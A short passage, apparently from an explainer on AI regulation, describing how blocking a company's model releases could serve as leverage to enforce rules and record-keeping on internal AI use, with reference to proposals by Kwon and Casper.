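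Release also gives regulators leverage, because the company wants to start earning money from the model. Among other penalties, Kwon and Casper consider blocking a company's releases until it shows that it has followed the rules on internal use. In the example, this would give the company a strong reason to keep good records from day 90. The penalty would matter much less to a company with no plans to release anything.
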